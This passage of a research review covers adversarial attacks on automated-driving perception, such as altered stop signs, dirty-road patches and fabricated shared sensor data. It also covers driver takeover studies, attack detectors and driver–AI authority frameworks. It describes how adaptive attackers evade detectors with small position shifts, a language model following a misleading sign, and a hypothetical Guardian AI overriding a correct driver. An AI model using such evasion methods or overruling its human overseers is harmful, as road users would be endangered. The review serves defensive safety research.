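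On average, neither group attributed what it saw to an attack, though the stop-sign group was slightly more open to the idea. The dirty-road group was more inclined to call it an accident. Their answers seem reasonable, because neither video showed an attacker and most dirty patches on real roads are just dirt, so "accident" is usually the better guess. Drivers have no good way to recognise malicious intent in the moment, and a framework for driver–AI collaboration should not depend on their doing so.

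Most of the stop-sign group missed the error. All 57 had seen a picture of an altered stop sign earlier in the survey, but only three explicitly mentioned that the sign in the video had been tampered with. In 54 accounts, the car or the AI stopped at the sign. Thirteen people thought that the AI had not stopped or that a human had intervened. Some answers counted towards both totals, since a car also stops when its driver brakes.

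The researchers suggest two reasons why these viewers may not have noticed the attack. Human drivers often overshoot stop signs, so the car's behaviour may have looked normal. The size and angle of the sign in the video may also have hidden the alteration. The result may therefore reflect the video as much as drivers' attentiveness.

The collision makes it hard to compare the groups. The dirty-road group was less satisfied with the car, more eager to take over, and more convinced that a human would have driven better. People who have just watched a car hit a truck would probably give those answers whatever had caused the swerve. Separating the effect of the attack from that of the crash would require a dirty-road video in which the car recovers and a stop-sign video that ends in a collision.

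Zhang and colleagues also asked participants what the car should have told the driver and sorted the answers by theme. One answer could fall under several themes.

| Information wanted | Dirty-road group (43) | Stop-sign group (57) |
|---|---|---|
| An alert | 34 (79.1%) | 19 (33.3%) |
| An explanation of the AI's decisions | 20 (46.5%) | 11 (19.3%) |
| An explanation of the AI's errors | 18 (41.9%) | 8 (14%) |
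| A request to take over | 11 (25.6%) | Not reported |
| A mention of the stop sign | Not applicable | 20 (35.1%) |

The dirty-road group seems to have wanted alerts more than twice as often as the stop-sign group, but the researchers asked the groups different questions. They asked the dirty-road group what information would let a driver take over safely, and the stop-sign group what information would let a driver avoid running the stop sign. The first question probably prompts people to think of alerts, and the second to think of the sign. The second also reveals that the car had broken a rule. Even so, 25 of the 57 people who were asked it gave answers suggesting that they might not have understood why a human needed to take over.

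Many of the messages participants wanted would not help with a silent failure. One person wanted a chime and a statement that the car could not detect part of the road ahead, but a car that has detected false lane lines can't give that warning. Another suggested a screen showing what the AI was detecting, such as an approaching stop sign. This could help even if the car detected no problem, because a driver who saw a stop sign on the road but not on the screen would have a reason to brake.

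### Noticing without taking over

A survey cannot show whether people would brake. For *Avara* (2024), Ma, Zhang and colleagues built a test platform from a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker. The participant sits in an automated car that drives at 30 mph through three junctions. The first has a clean stop sign, the second a dirty one and the third an altered one. The car stops at the first two signs but does not stop at the third. The participant can take over at any time with hand-held controllers. The researchers recruited 89 people for the main study, according to their account of the method, but their introduction gives 60.

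Participants looked longer at the altered signs than at the dirty ones and rated them as more abnormal (3.60 versus 2.28 on a scale where 5 means very abnormal). But only 37 people (42%) took over at the altered sign on their first drive. Afterwards, 57 correctly reported that the car had behaved abnormally at the third junction. At least 20 people therefore noticed the failure without taking over, perhaps because they realised it only as the car drove past the sign.

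People did not necessarily take over when a sign attracted their attention. One type of altered sign differed far more from a clean sign than the others did, according to a standard measure of how visible an alteration is. People looked at it for a relatively long time, but only 52% took over, the lowest rate Ma and colleagues report for any type. The highest rate, 81%, was for signs that appeared to be partly in shadow. One participant slowed down to get a better look at a shadowed sign, and another took over after seeing what looked like a big black hole and wondering whether something was broken. Neither mentioned an attack. These rates are hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 42%, which is lower than all of them, so the order is probably more informative than the exact percentages.

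The fixed order of the junctions weakens the comparison between dirty and altered signs. The altered sign always came last and was the only one the car drove straight past. Participants rated all three signs after the drive, so the car's failure may have made them remember the altered sign as strange. The researchers chose this order because, in a pilot study where the altered sign came second, the failure surprised many participants and made them more cautious at the next junction.

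Participants then had a short lesson on adversarial attacks and repeated the drive. This time 57 people (64%) took over. No comparison group repeated the drive without the lesson, so practice may explain some or all of the increase.

For the master's thesis *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks* (2022), supervised by Erika Miller, Aliebrahimi tested 20 drivers in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The simulated Level 2 car travelled at 55 mph. Aliebrahimi told participants to monitor the road and take over if necessary, but did not mention security.

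Each person completed four drives of about four minutes and faced a different attack in the last minute of each. In one attack, a bright light repeatedly hid the road from the driver and blinded the car's sensors. In another, the car failed to recognise an altered stop sign. A third attack made the instrument panel go blank repeatedly, and a fourth made the traffic lights at a junction change every two seconds. Aliebrahimi treated stopping the car as the safest response to all four.

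| Attack (20 drivers each) | Noticed and stopped | Noticed but did not stop | Stopped without noticing | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 12 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Altered stop sign | 7 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Blank instrument panel | 0 | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Changing traffic lights | 13 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Drivers noticed the unusual event in 72 of the 80 drives but stopped in only 32 of those. At the stop sign, 15 people noticed the alteration and fewer than half of them stopped. Three of the five who did not notice it stopped anyway. Aliebrahimi thinks these three saw that the car was not going to stop, which would mean they reached the third step without the first.

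In the bright-light drive, seven people let the car continue even though they could not see the road, which Aliebrahimi attributes to excessive trust. The instrument panel drive is a less convincing example of excessive trust, because a blank panel does not affect how the car steers or brakes, and stopping suddenly at 55 mph is dangerous. The 19 people who noticed the blank panel and carried on may have made the right choice.

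The test for noticing was also easy. After each drive, participants chose the unusual event from a multiple-choice list. For the stop-sign drive, the options were a physical change to the stop sign, a traffic light that was off, an animal at the roadside, and "not sure". Some people may have guessed or ruled out the wrong answers. The question measured only noticing, and a driver can notice stickers without thinking about how the software will read them. Participants were also told to watch the road, and a Level 3 driver who was reading messages would probably notice less.

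Aliebrahimi also looked at whether people who knew more about cybersecurity had better situation awareness. After each drive, participants answered one question about the attack and three about the scene, such as what colour the car behind was. They later completed a survey on cybersecurity. In seven of 28 comparisons, higher awareness scores were associated with a particular survey answer, such as knowing what "spoofing" means, considering firewalls important or feeling protected against identity theft.

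The seven positive results in 28 comparisons are weak evidence that cybersecurity knowledge helps. Chance alone would produce one or two, and another appears to contain an error because its test statistic is too small for the reported p-value. With 20 participants divided among several levels of familiarity, some groups must have been tiny. Aliebrahimi also compared knowledge with awareness scores, not takeovers, so the results are not direct evidence that a cybersecurity course would make drivers brake.

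Higher awareness scores did not go with more stopping. Participants averaged 1.70 out of 4 on the traffic-light drive, where 14 people stopped, and 2.05 on the instrument-panel drive, where nobody stopped. Aliebrahimi suggests that people stopped at the traffic lights because they already knew the danger of entering a junction on red. If that is right, drivers will respond best to attacks that resemble hazards they know.

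Some engineering models treat drivers as much more predictable. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), a simulation study, represents driver reactions with fixed rules and thresholds but acknowledges that real people may behave differently in an emergency. A rule that drivers stop once they notice something wrong with a stop sign would have failed in Aliebrahimi's experiment, where 8 of the 15 people who noticed did not stop.

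*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a test in which 60 people watched recorded drives and pressed a key whenever something seemed abnormal. The key presses record when viewers notice a problem without relying on their memory, but they don't show whether viewers expected the car to swerve or would have responded.

*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) suggests that awareness does matter for takeovers. This simulator study of silent failures tested interfaces designed to improve drivers' awareness of what was coming, under different lighting and with hazards that were easier or harder to see. Its statistical models suggest that the interfaces influenced takeovers indirectly, through drivers' situation awareness. This does not necessarily contradict Aliebrahimi's results, because the two studies measured awareness differently. *From Awareness to Intent*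 used drivers' own ratings, while drivers in Aliebrahimi's study could lose a point for forgetting details they didn't need in order to stop at a junction, such as the colour of the car behind.

### Why lower trust is not the same as calibrated trust

Zhang and colleagues measured trust at the start and end of their survey. The gap between the dirty-road and stop-sign groups had widened by the end, and in their slides the researchers attribute the fall in trust to the people who had watched the dirty-road video. Those people also became warier of AI in driving. The stop-sign group did not, even though the car they saw had also failed.

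Trust seems to have depended more on whether people saw a crash than on whether the car made an error. Most of the stop-sign group thought the car had stopped at the sign, so they had no reason to trust it less. The car had actually made an error that could kill somebody at a busier junction.

The dirty-road group had good reason to lower its trust, but the lower trust was not necessarily better calibrated. Suppose a driver's trust in the car starts at 6 out of 7 on both clean roads and dirty-road patches. After learning about the attack, a well-calibrated driver might stay at 6 on clean roads and drop to 1 on patches. A driver who instead drops to 4 everywhere now trusts the car too little on clean roads and still far too much on patches, and is no better at telling when to take over.

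The survey asked about trust in AI for driving in general, so it could not distinguish between these two drivers. Participants who blamed ice may have become more cautious in the wrong conditions, because they would have a reason to watch the car more closely in icy weather but not on a dirty road in summer.

One participant in the virtual-reality study took over at every junction, explaining that they could never fully trust an automated vehicle. Ma and colleagues treated the result as an outlier because the takeover at the altered sign did not show whether the participant had noticed the alteration. A driver this distrustful would be safe at an altered stop sign but would get little benefit from the automation.

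Lower trust can still be useful. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, people with higher trust in the automation paid less attention to monitoring. A more sceptical driver may therefore look up more often and be more likely to notice an odd sign or a car drifting out of its lane. But drivers do not learn which objects can mislead the software just by looking up more often.

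To test calibration, researchers have to vary what the car can do and check whether drivers' trust changes to match. In *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, Chen and Liu (2025) tested 60 participants in a driving simulator, none of whom had experience of automated vehicles. The simulated car recognised road events with 93%, 80% or 60% reliability, and its errors were either false alarms or misses. In the Penn State simulator study, Li and colleagues exposed each participant to different levels of reliability, and varied the attack type and explanation between participants. Their preliminary results suggest that explanations helped more with some attacks than with others.

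Varying reliability can show whether drivers trust a car that is 93% reliable more than one that is 60% reliable. Drivers need finer judgement during an attack, because a car might read 99 stop signs correctly and miss the hundredth, which someone has altered. A driver with calibrated trust would have to let the car handle the first 99 and brake for the last one.

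## When the vehicle should suspect an attack

Few drivers could pick out the one altered stop sign in a hundred, so the vehicle has to help notice attacks. An attack detector estimates whether someone is manipulating the vehicle's inputs. Some detectors perform well in simulation, but an alarm is harder to interpret when nearly every road the car uses is free of attacks.

### Suspicion and confidence

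Suspicion here means the probability that someone is manipulating the vehicle's inputs, given everything the vehicle has measured so far. Confidence is the score that perception software gives its own answer, such as 0.95 for a speed-limit sign. The score reflects how well the image fits patterns from training, and the software does not check whether the image has been manipulated.

Fog lowers a car's confidence in its reading of every sign it passes, but is no reason to suspect an attack. In Eykholt and colleagues' experiment, one classifier was often highly confident in its wrong reading of the altered stop sign. A car whose map showed a stop sign at that junction would still have had good reason to suspect an attack.

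Roadworks, worn paint and a knocked camera all produce inconsistent data, so a high probability that something is wrong is not enough reason to suspect an attack. The car cannot measure intent, but it can weigh explanations. Heavy snow explains a disagreement between camera and radar quite well. If three cars in a row get the same disagreement at the same spot on a clear day, snow and broken sensors are both poor explanations, and tampering becomes more likely.

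### Sources of suspicion

Disagreement between sensors, such as a camera and a radar that measure different distances, is one warning sign, but healthy sensors also disagree. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested an existing detector that matches objects in camera images with objects in lidar data. It caught about 80% of one type of attack, but its false-positive rate was 26%. Ordinary mistakes in camera or lidar processing, which are common with distant objects, could trigger it.

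A vehicle can check for false lane lines against a map and for false signs against traffic rules. A stop sign beside a highway where cars travel at 65 mph is suspicious even if the sign looks perfect. *WIP: From Detection to Explanation* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and reports a test at Clemson University of whether language models could make such judgements. One model generated 40 short driving scenarios from the American manual on road signs, 20 that followed the rules and 20 that broke them. Nine other models then classified each scenario as consistent or inconsistent. The best, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got 37 right (92.5%), while the worst, a small Llama model, got 20 right, no better than chance.

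Fernandez and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method distinguishes harmless sensor errors from manipulation, but the experiment did not test this. The harmless scenarios contained no sensor errors, only signs that obeyed the rules. The adversarial scenarios contained signs that broke the rules, which a careless road crew could also produce. The models read finished text descriptions, so the experiment included no camera errors, and the researchers intend the tool for analysing records after a drive. Newer models might score higher on the same texts, but with only 20 harmless scenes, even a perfect score would be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 14%. In earlier Clemson work by Aldeen, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, models that can process images detected one kind of manipulated traffic sign with an average accuracy of 82.52%.

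Data can also show motion that is physically implausible. The car in front cannot jump ten metres closer in a tenth of a second, so data showing such a jump must be wrong. *Kalman Filter based Attack Detection for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, by Yang, Nan and colleagues, applies this idea to cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The paper models how the two cars move and uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the next measurement from earlier ones and corrects itself as new data arrives. A measurement far from the prediction is suspicious.

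Gentle manipulation can look like ordinary driving. *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance while remaining stealthy* (2021) tested a detector that scored each car's speed record by how far it departed from normal patterns. The test covered all the compromised cars in the simulations and 1,000 harmless ones. The detector could not pick out the compromised cars, even though some of the attacks had meaningfully disrupted traffic. Longer and stronger attacks produced higher scores. In extreme cases the detector found clusters of cars moving oddly, but it could not separate the compromised cars from the ones reacting to them.

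*Detecting stealthy cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2023) reports much better results from simulated traffic on a ring road. The detector caught practically every attacked sample (a recall of 1.00), and 75–85% of its alarms were genuine (its precision). The attacks added random errors to the car's acceleration or its sensor readings, or delayed the readings by a second. Random errors are probably easier to detect than a slow, deliberate push in one direction, so these results do not show that the problem of stealthy attacks is solved.

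In collaborative perception, nearby vehicles exchange sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. A malicious participant can exploit this by sending data that adds a nonexistent car or removes a real one. Vehicles can check one another's data for such attacks. In the detector that Zhang, Jin and colleagues designed, each vehicle shares a map marking the road around it as free, occupied or unknown. The detector raises an alarm if the combined data shows a car where an honest vehicle measured empty road.

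The detector caught 91.5% of attacks in simulation, with a false-positive rate of 3%. The simulation had 300 scenes with an invented vehicle and 300 with a hidden one, and each scene had three to five connected cars, one of them malicious. The detector caught every instance of an older, crude attack that filled the scene with dozens of errors, but only 81–84% of the attacks the researchers had designed themselves. They also recorded eight scenes with three real cars on a closed test site, where the detector could generally raise the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. That may be enough for automatic brakes, but it is less than the 2.5 seconds Sato and colleagues allow for a driver's reaction.

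The method needs an honest car that can see the spot in question. In the simulated scenes, honest cars covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim, but a lone car on an empty road has no other cars to check against. The shared maps record obstacles but not lane lines, so they would not expose a dirty-road patch. Sharing lane lines might not help either if all the cars run the same software.

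The driver provides evidence that does not depend on the car's software. If a driver suddenly holds the wheel against the automation on an apparently clear road, the lane lines the car has detected may be wrong. But drivers also intervene to avoid potholes or because they dislike how the car drives, and one participant in Ma and colleagues' virtual-reality study took over at every junction. A sharp correction at an odd moment is therefore better evidence than a gentle one. At Level 3, the absence of a correction is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because the driver may be reading.

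### Attackers who know the detector

Error rates describe how a detector performs against the attacks its designers tried, but an attacker who knows the detector can look for others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues demonstrated this on CARLO, an older detector that relies on lidar beams being unable to pass through a solid car. CARLO caught 77.7% of their attacks with a false-positive rate of 3.9%. When they adapted the false data to break that rule less often, detection fell to 63.8% and the false-positive rate rose to 14.7%. The attack's success rate dropped by only 5.6%.

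Their own detector did better against an attacker who also shares a false map. A car trusts its own lidar over anyone else's, so a map that contradicts it exposes the sender. Three years later, however, two of the same researchers evaded the detector in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026). The new attack shifted the apparent position of a real car by no more than half a metre in each frame, instead of adding or removing cars. A four-metre car that appears half a metre out of place still covers most of its true position, so the conflict with other vehicles' maps is too small to trigger an alarm.

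With its false-positive rate set at 5%, the 2023 detector caught only 5–13% of these attacks, little better than raising alarms at random. The small shifts still had large effects because the driving software tracks each car over time and predicts where it will go. In simulations where the attacked vehicle could react, it braked unnecessarily in 9 of 12 runs. Under the reverse attack, it braked dangerously late for a stopped car in 4 of 10 runs.

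Zhang, Zhang and Mao also built a new detector, PoseGuard, which concentrates on objects near the car's planned path and compares the different vehicles' data about each object separately. Earlier detectors compared whole scenes, and the manipulation changed less than 0.3% of the scene, so they could not distinguish it from ordinary differences. PoseGuard caught 58–84% of the attacks in simulation and 49–53% on data recorded from real vehicles, with a false-positive rate of 5%.

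An attacker who knew about PoseGuard could use a weaker manipulation that is harder to detect. In single-frame tests, this weaker version still moved the car roughly to the intended place in 42–68% of simulated cases, and PoseGuard caught only 9–15% of the attempts. Zhang, Zhang and Mao present this as a trade-off between reliability and concealment. Many attackers would probably accept it, since an attacker who can try again with the next car does not need to succeed every time.

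### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that attackers have tampered with one road segment in every 100,000. This figure is invented for illustration, since no reliable count seems to exist. Suppose also that a car checks each segment once, using a detector with the 2023 headline rates of 91.5% detection and 3% false positives. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is genuine:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.915 × 0.00001) / (0.915 × 0.00001 + 0.03 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0003

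In 100,000 segments containing one attack, the detector has a 91.5% chance of catching the attack and raises about 3,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 3,300 is genuine. The false-positive rate has to fall, because even a detector that caught every attack would still raise about 3,000 false alarms for each genuine one.

The same calculation makes the other detectors comparable. It assumes each published rate applies once per road segment, which none of the researchers measured, so only the rough size of the numbers is meaningful.

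| Detector and test | Attacks caught | False positives | Alarms for each genuine one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared maps, 2023 simulation | 91.5% | 3% | About 3,300 |
| Shared maps against half-metre shifts | 5–13% | 5% | 38,000–100,000 |
| PoseGuard, simulation | 58–84% | 5% | 6,000–8,600 |
| PoseGuard, real-world data | 49–53% | 5% | 9,400–10,200 |
| Camera and lidar matching | About 80% | 26% | About 32,500 |
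| Cruise-control detector on the ring road | About 100% | 18–33% (inferred) | 18,000–33,000 |

The last row may look surprising, because Li, Shang and colleagues reported that at least three-quarters of their alarms were genuine. But precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. Half the data in the sample test they show came from attacked cars, and their accuracy figures elsewhere fit the same split. With that split, a precision of 0.85 implies a false-positive rate of about 18%, and 0.75 implies about 33%. On a road where attacks are rare, almost all of such a detector's alarms would be false.

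A second check makes an alarm much more likely to be genuine if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose the car has two detectors with the 2023 rates and counts an alarm only when both agree. False alarms fall to 3% of 3%, or about 90 per 100,000 segments, and roughly one alarm in 110 is genuine. If three such detectors must agree, about one in 4.5 is genuine. However, the car also misses more attacks, because two detectors both catch an attack only 84% of the time, and all three do so only 77% of the time.

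Two detectors in the same car are unlikely to be fully independent. Low sun, for example, could disrupt both the camera's lane detector and the software that compares the camera image with the map. If half of one detector's false alarms also set off the other, the share of joint alarms that are genuine falls from one in 110 to about one in 1,800. A lidar check and a map check probably share fewer causes of error than two programs analysing the same camera picture.

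The starting probability of an attack matters just as much, and it can vary by location. If other cars have reported trouble at a bend and the chance of an attack there is one in ten, a single alarm from the original detector is genuine 77% of the time. This is a good reason for vehicles to share reports even when no single report is convincing.

How often the car raises a false alarm also depends on what counts as one check. Zhang, Jin and colleagues calculated their rates from lidar images, and a lidar may produce ten a second. If every image had an independent 3% chance of causing a false alarm, the car would raise one about every three seconds. But consecutive images are so alike that their errors would come in clusters, which makes the true rate hard to predict. Designers could easily remove many false alarms, though, because over 80% came from places at least 60 metres from any honest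 car, beyond the range of the shared maps.

### What misses and false alarms do to drivers

If each road segment is one kilometre long and the false-positive rate is 3%, a driver who covers 40 kilometres a day would get slightly more than one false alarm a day. The same driver would meet a real attack about once in seven years. By then the driver would have had some 3,000 false warnings and would have good reason to ignore the next one.

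*Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) reports a simulator study of how drivers respond when automatic emergency braking misses hazards or raises false alarms. Its 48 participants drove through a suburb with a system that made one of these kinds of error or worked perfectly. Drivers were more vigilant with less sensitive systems and performed better during a potentially fatal failure. Higher levels of automation made their performance significantly worse, whichever kind of error the braking system made.

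The researchers describe the cars as Level 3 but required drivers to monitor the system for failures, as drivers must at Level 2. A Level 3 driver who is looking at a screen may not notice a miss, and so may not learn from it.

The study's apparent support for detectors that miss more and interrupt less does not carry over to attacks. Misses presumably made the participants vigilant because they experienced them and learned that the system was fallible. A driver who meets one attack in seven years has no chance to learn this beforehand, and the first missed attack may cause a crash. The same driver would get false alarms every day, and false alarms went with lower vigilance in the simulator.

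### Levels of suspicion instead of a single alarm

An alarm that is genuine once in 3,300 times can still be worth acting on if a needless response causes little harm or inconvenience. Let p be the level of suspicion, H the harm a response would prevent if there is an attack, and C the harm or inconvenience it would cause if there is none. Responding is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C.

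Suppose an attack does 10,000 units of harm if the vehicle does not respond, another invented figure. If slowing slightly does one unit of harm and would prevent the attack's harm, it is worthwhile once the probability of an attack passes about 1 in 10,000, so one alarm is enough. Emergency braking might do 500 units of harm, because the car behind could hit the vehicle. It would be worthwhile only once the probability passes about 1 in 21, which would take three agreeing detectors.

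This is the case for graded suspicion. The vehicle keeps a running estimate and matches its response to the level, instead of waiting for one alarm that has to justify everything. With the invented attack rate and the 2023 error rates, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Evidence | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Background | No alarm | About 1 in 1.1 million |
| Raised | One alarm | About 1 in 3,300 |
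| High | Two independent checks agree | About 1 in 110 |
| Severe | Three independent checks agree, or one alarm at a place where other cars have reported trouble | About 1 in 4.5, or higher |

At the raised level, the car might only run extra checks and leave more room, and save takeover requests and stops for the higher levels. The estimated likelihood of an attack should fall as the car covers clean road, but it must also be able to rise quickly. A dirty-road patch can make a car leave its lane in under a second, so a detector that waits several seconds for evidence before moving up a level would be too slow.

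Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026) take the opposite approach in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, where a single yes-or-no flag switches cruise control to emergency braking. They prove that this can mitigate attacks and help prevent collisions, assuming the detector is accurate and fast enough. Engineers can verify one switch more easily than several levels of response, and a car following closely may have no time for a milder response. But the proof is less useful if the detector does not meet that assumption. A detector that raised false alarms on 3% of one-kilometre segments would make the car brake hard about every 33 kilometres.

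The main objection to graded warnings is that they may confuse drivers. A driver with two seconds to act needs to know whether to brake, and "suspicion: high" does not make that clear. Drivers may also disagree about what a level means, or stop paying attention to a display that keeps changing. None of the detector tests described here measured how drivers respond to graded warnings, so these problems remain a serious possibility.

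However, it applies mainly to what the driver sees. A car could use four levels internally and show the driver only one warning, when the driver needs to act. The hidden levels would still affect how the car drives, and a driver whose car slows on a clear road for no apparent reason may press the accelerator and cancel the precaution.

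## Who detects, who decides and who is responsible

Suppose an attack detector raises an alarm and the car slows down, but the driver sees a clear road and presses the accelerator. The car's designers must have decided in advance whose command takes priority. If there is a crash, a court may have to determine who is responsible.

### Four meanings of responsibility

"Responsible" can refer to four things here. Monitoring is the task of watching for trouble. Authority determines whose command the car follows when the driver and the software disagree. Ability means having the information, attention, controls and time to prevent harm. Liability means facing punishment or paying compensation afterwards.

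On the dirty-road patch, the four fall to different parties:

| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The driver | The car |
| Authority | The driver, who can steer against the automation | The driver, who may be reading |
| Ability | The driver, but only by acting before the swerve | Probably nobody, if the car detects nothing |
| Liability | Usually the driver | Depends on the country |

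A person assigned to monitor an automated vehicle may still be unable to act in time. In 2018, an automated test vehicle with an operator on board struck a pedestrian. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the system detected the pedestrian and predicted her path only a few seconds before impact, too late for the operator to use the emergency brake. American investigators also found that the operator had been looking at a phone. An attentive operator might have done better, but one who relied on the car to identify the danger would have had almost no time to react.

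No attacker was involved in that crash, or in one in Taiwan in 2020, when a car drove into an overturned lorry. The car's cameras may have mistaken the lorry's white roof for an overexposed part of the scene. Drivers in Level 2 crashes like this one had both the duty to watch and the authority to brake, but JRC notes that they may have relied too much on the automation and been unable to take back control in time.

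Monitoring also fails when the monitor has no authority to act. In one of Burbano and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o detected a danger but still followed a misleading sign.

Making people liable for failures they cannot prevent does little for safety. The threat of a fine might persuade a Level 3 driver to look up more often, but it could not make anyone react fast enough to stop the swerve in Sato and colleagues' tests. It would also be a mistake to remove liability from everyone who can improve the car, because a manufacturer that never pays for silent failures has less reason to invest in detecting them.

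Detection, decision-making authority, the ability to respond and liability do not all have to belong to one party. For example, an insurer can pay for a crash without monitoring anything. But whoever detects an attack needs a quick way to reach somebody with the authority and ability to respond, and at least part of the liability should fall on those who could have reduced the risk.

### Advisor, Co-Pilot and Guardian

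The SAE levels describe who controls the car but offer little guidance on how the driver and the AI should work together from moment to moment. Huang, Jin and Lo (2025) make this criticism in *Beyond Levels of Driving Automation* and propose a "triadic" framework in which the AI takes one of three roles. They do not discuss attacks, so the last column of the table is an inference.

| Role | What the AI may do | What may happen if the AI is deceived |
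|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Warn and suggest, but never control the car | It stays silent or gives false warnings, and the driver keeps control |
| Co-Pilot | Adjust the steering, brakes or speed, subject to the driver's override | It pushes the wheel the wrong way, and the driver can push back |
| Guardian | Take full control in an emergency, even against the driver | It blocks the driver's correct response |

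The Advisor does the least damage when an attack deceives it, but it also offers the least help. A driver who expects lane warnings may assume the lane is clear when none comes. An Advisor that mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign will not warn the driver to stop.

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the Co-Pilot applies 10% steering torque to help with a merge. A driver with a firm grip could probably resist that much, but the Co-Pilot gives more help when eye tracking or other measurements suggest that the driver is not paying attention. During an attack, the deceived software would therefore have the most influence over the car when the driver was least able to correct it.

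The Guardian brakes or steers to avoid a collision, and Huang and colleagues suggest that it might act when the collision risk passes a threshold such as 95%. The threshold stops the software from intervening when it is unsure, but doesn't protect the driver if an attack makes it confidently wrong. The software calculates the risk from what it perceives on the road, and the classifier in Eykholt and colleagues' study often misread a stop sign with high confidence. Raising the threshold to 99% would not help if the attack produced an apparent risk of 99.9%.

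The evidence for the framework comes from an online survey about electric scooters, in which 519 people rated the three roles as equally useful and satisfying. Huang and colleagues chose scooters because they are simple and less risky for an early test, and further driving studies are under way. The survey is useful evidence about preferences, but people who like the idea of a Guardian may feel differently after it has taken control unnecessarily.

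### The DEV framework

*DEV* (Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) proposes adjusting the amount of automation continuously during a drive instead of giving the AI a named role. DEV stands for driver, environment and vehicle. The car would estimate how much the driver can contribute, how demanding the surroundings are, and how much of the driving its automation can do.

The driver involvement deficit (DID) runs from 0, for somebody fully able to drive, to 1, for somebody who cannot contribute at all. The vehicle engagement deficit (VED) runs from 0, for full automation, to 1, for none. With the complexity of the surroundings held constant, Halin and colleagues combine the two into a cumulative deficit (CD):

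CD = VED + DID − 1

At a CD of zero, the driver and the car together can barely perform the whole driving task, and below zero they have capacity to spare. Above zero they cannot drive safely even with perfect cooperation, so the car should act before the CD exceeds zero, for instance by making a safety stop.

An example with invented values shows how this applies to a deceived AI. A driver is reading (DID = 0.7) in a car whose automation can handle most of the trip (VED = 0.2). The CD is −0.1, so the car keeps driving. When the car reaches a dirty-road patch, the CD stays at −0.1 because the VED measures whether the lane-keeping feature is available, and it still is. If the VED also reflected that the car could no longer locate its lane, it might rise to 0.9. The CD would then be 0.6, far into the region that calls for a stop.

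The environment index would not show the problem either, because Halin and colleagues define complexity as the resources a driver would need to drive safely in the surroundings, and a human driver needs very few to handle a dirty patch on a straight road.

One fix is to reduce the automation's assumed capacity by the probability of an attack. If that probability is 1 in 110, the capacity in the example falls only from 0.8 to 0.793, and the CD barely changes. If it is 1 in 4.5, as in the earlier calculation when three independent detectors agreed, the capacity falls to about 0.62. The VED then rises to 0.38 and the CD to 0.08, which is enough for a safety stop. This fix doesn't account for how much harm an attack could do, so when an attack is less likely, the car would still need the separate rule for minor precautions such as slowing slightly.

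A harder problem is that DEV adds the two contributions. If an attack makes the car steer left while an attentive driver steers right, the two inputs cancel out, and more automation makes things worse. Halin and colleagues state that their zero line assumes perfect cooperation, and they leave open how to calculate the indexes and how to include different forms of cooperation.

The framework is still useful because it treats ability as changing during the drive. A legal duty to take over does not lower the DID of a driver who is asleep. The safety stop also lets the car respond without depending on that driver.

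### When the AI overrides a driver who is right

Suppose a printed pattern beside the road makes the car detect a nonexistent obstacle in the middle of the lane. The driver sees an empty road and holds the wheel straight. The Guardian calculates that a collision is almost certain, classes the driver's steering as an error and swerves into the next lane, where there is a motorcyclist.

Here the driver was monitoring, understood the road and had time to respond, but lacked the authority to do so. Under the framework, the Guardian is supposed to explain an intervention afterwards, but its explanation would also be wrong, because it would report that it had avoided a hazard when it had not.

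Still, drivers fall asleep, panic and press the wrong pedal far more often than anyone plants such a pattern. A rule that always favours the driver would prevent some rescues in ordinary traffic in order to protect against a rare attack. Designers have at least three options:

| Who has priority | Driver right, AI deceived | Driver wrong, AI right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the driver | The driver can prevent the crash | The driver can cancel a rescue | Gives no protection if the driver does nothing |
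| Always the AI | The AI can cause the crash | The AI can prevent the crash | An attacker who deceives the AI also defeats the driver |
| Shifts with suspicion | Depends on whether suspicion rises in time | The AI usually keeps its power to help | A silent attack leaves suspicion low |

Shifting priority looks like the natural compromise, since the AI could keep its emergency powers on ordinary roads and lose them as evidence of an attack accumulated. A serious weakness is that the AI would also keep these powers during any attack the car did not detect.

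The disagreement itself can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose, as before, that attackers have tampered with one road segment in 100,000. Suppose also that an attentive driver resists the automation in half of all attacks, and on one clean segment in 10,000, perhaps to avoid a pothole. These figures are invented too. The odds of an attack when the driver resists are:

(1 / 100,000) × (0.5 / 0.0001) = 0.05

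That is a probability of about 1 in 21, without an alarm from any detector. If the 2023 shared-map detector also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the driver's, the probability rises to about 60%, compared with only 1 in 3,300 for an alarm alone. The car should therefore count a driver's resistance as evidence before deciding whether to overrule it.

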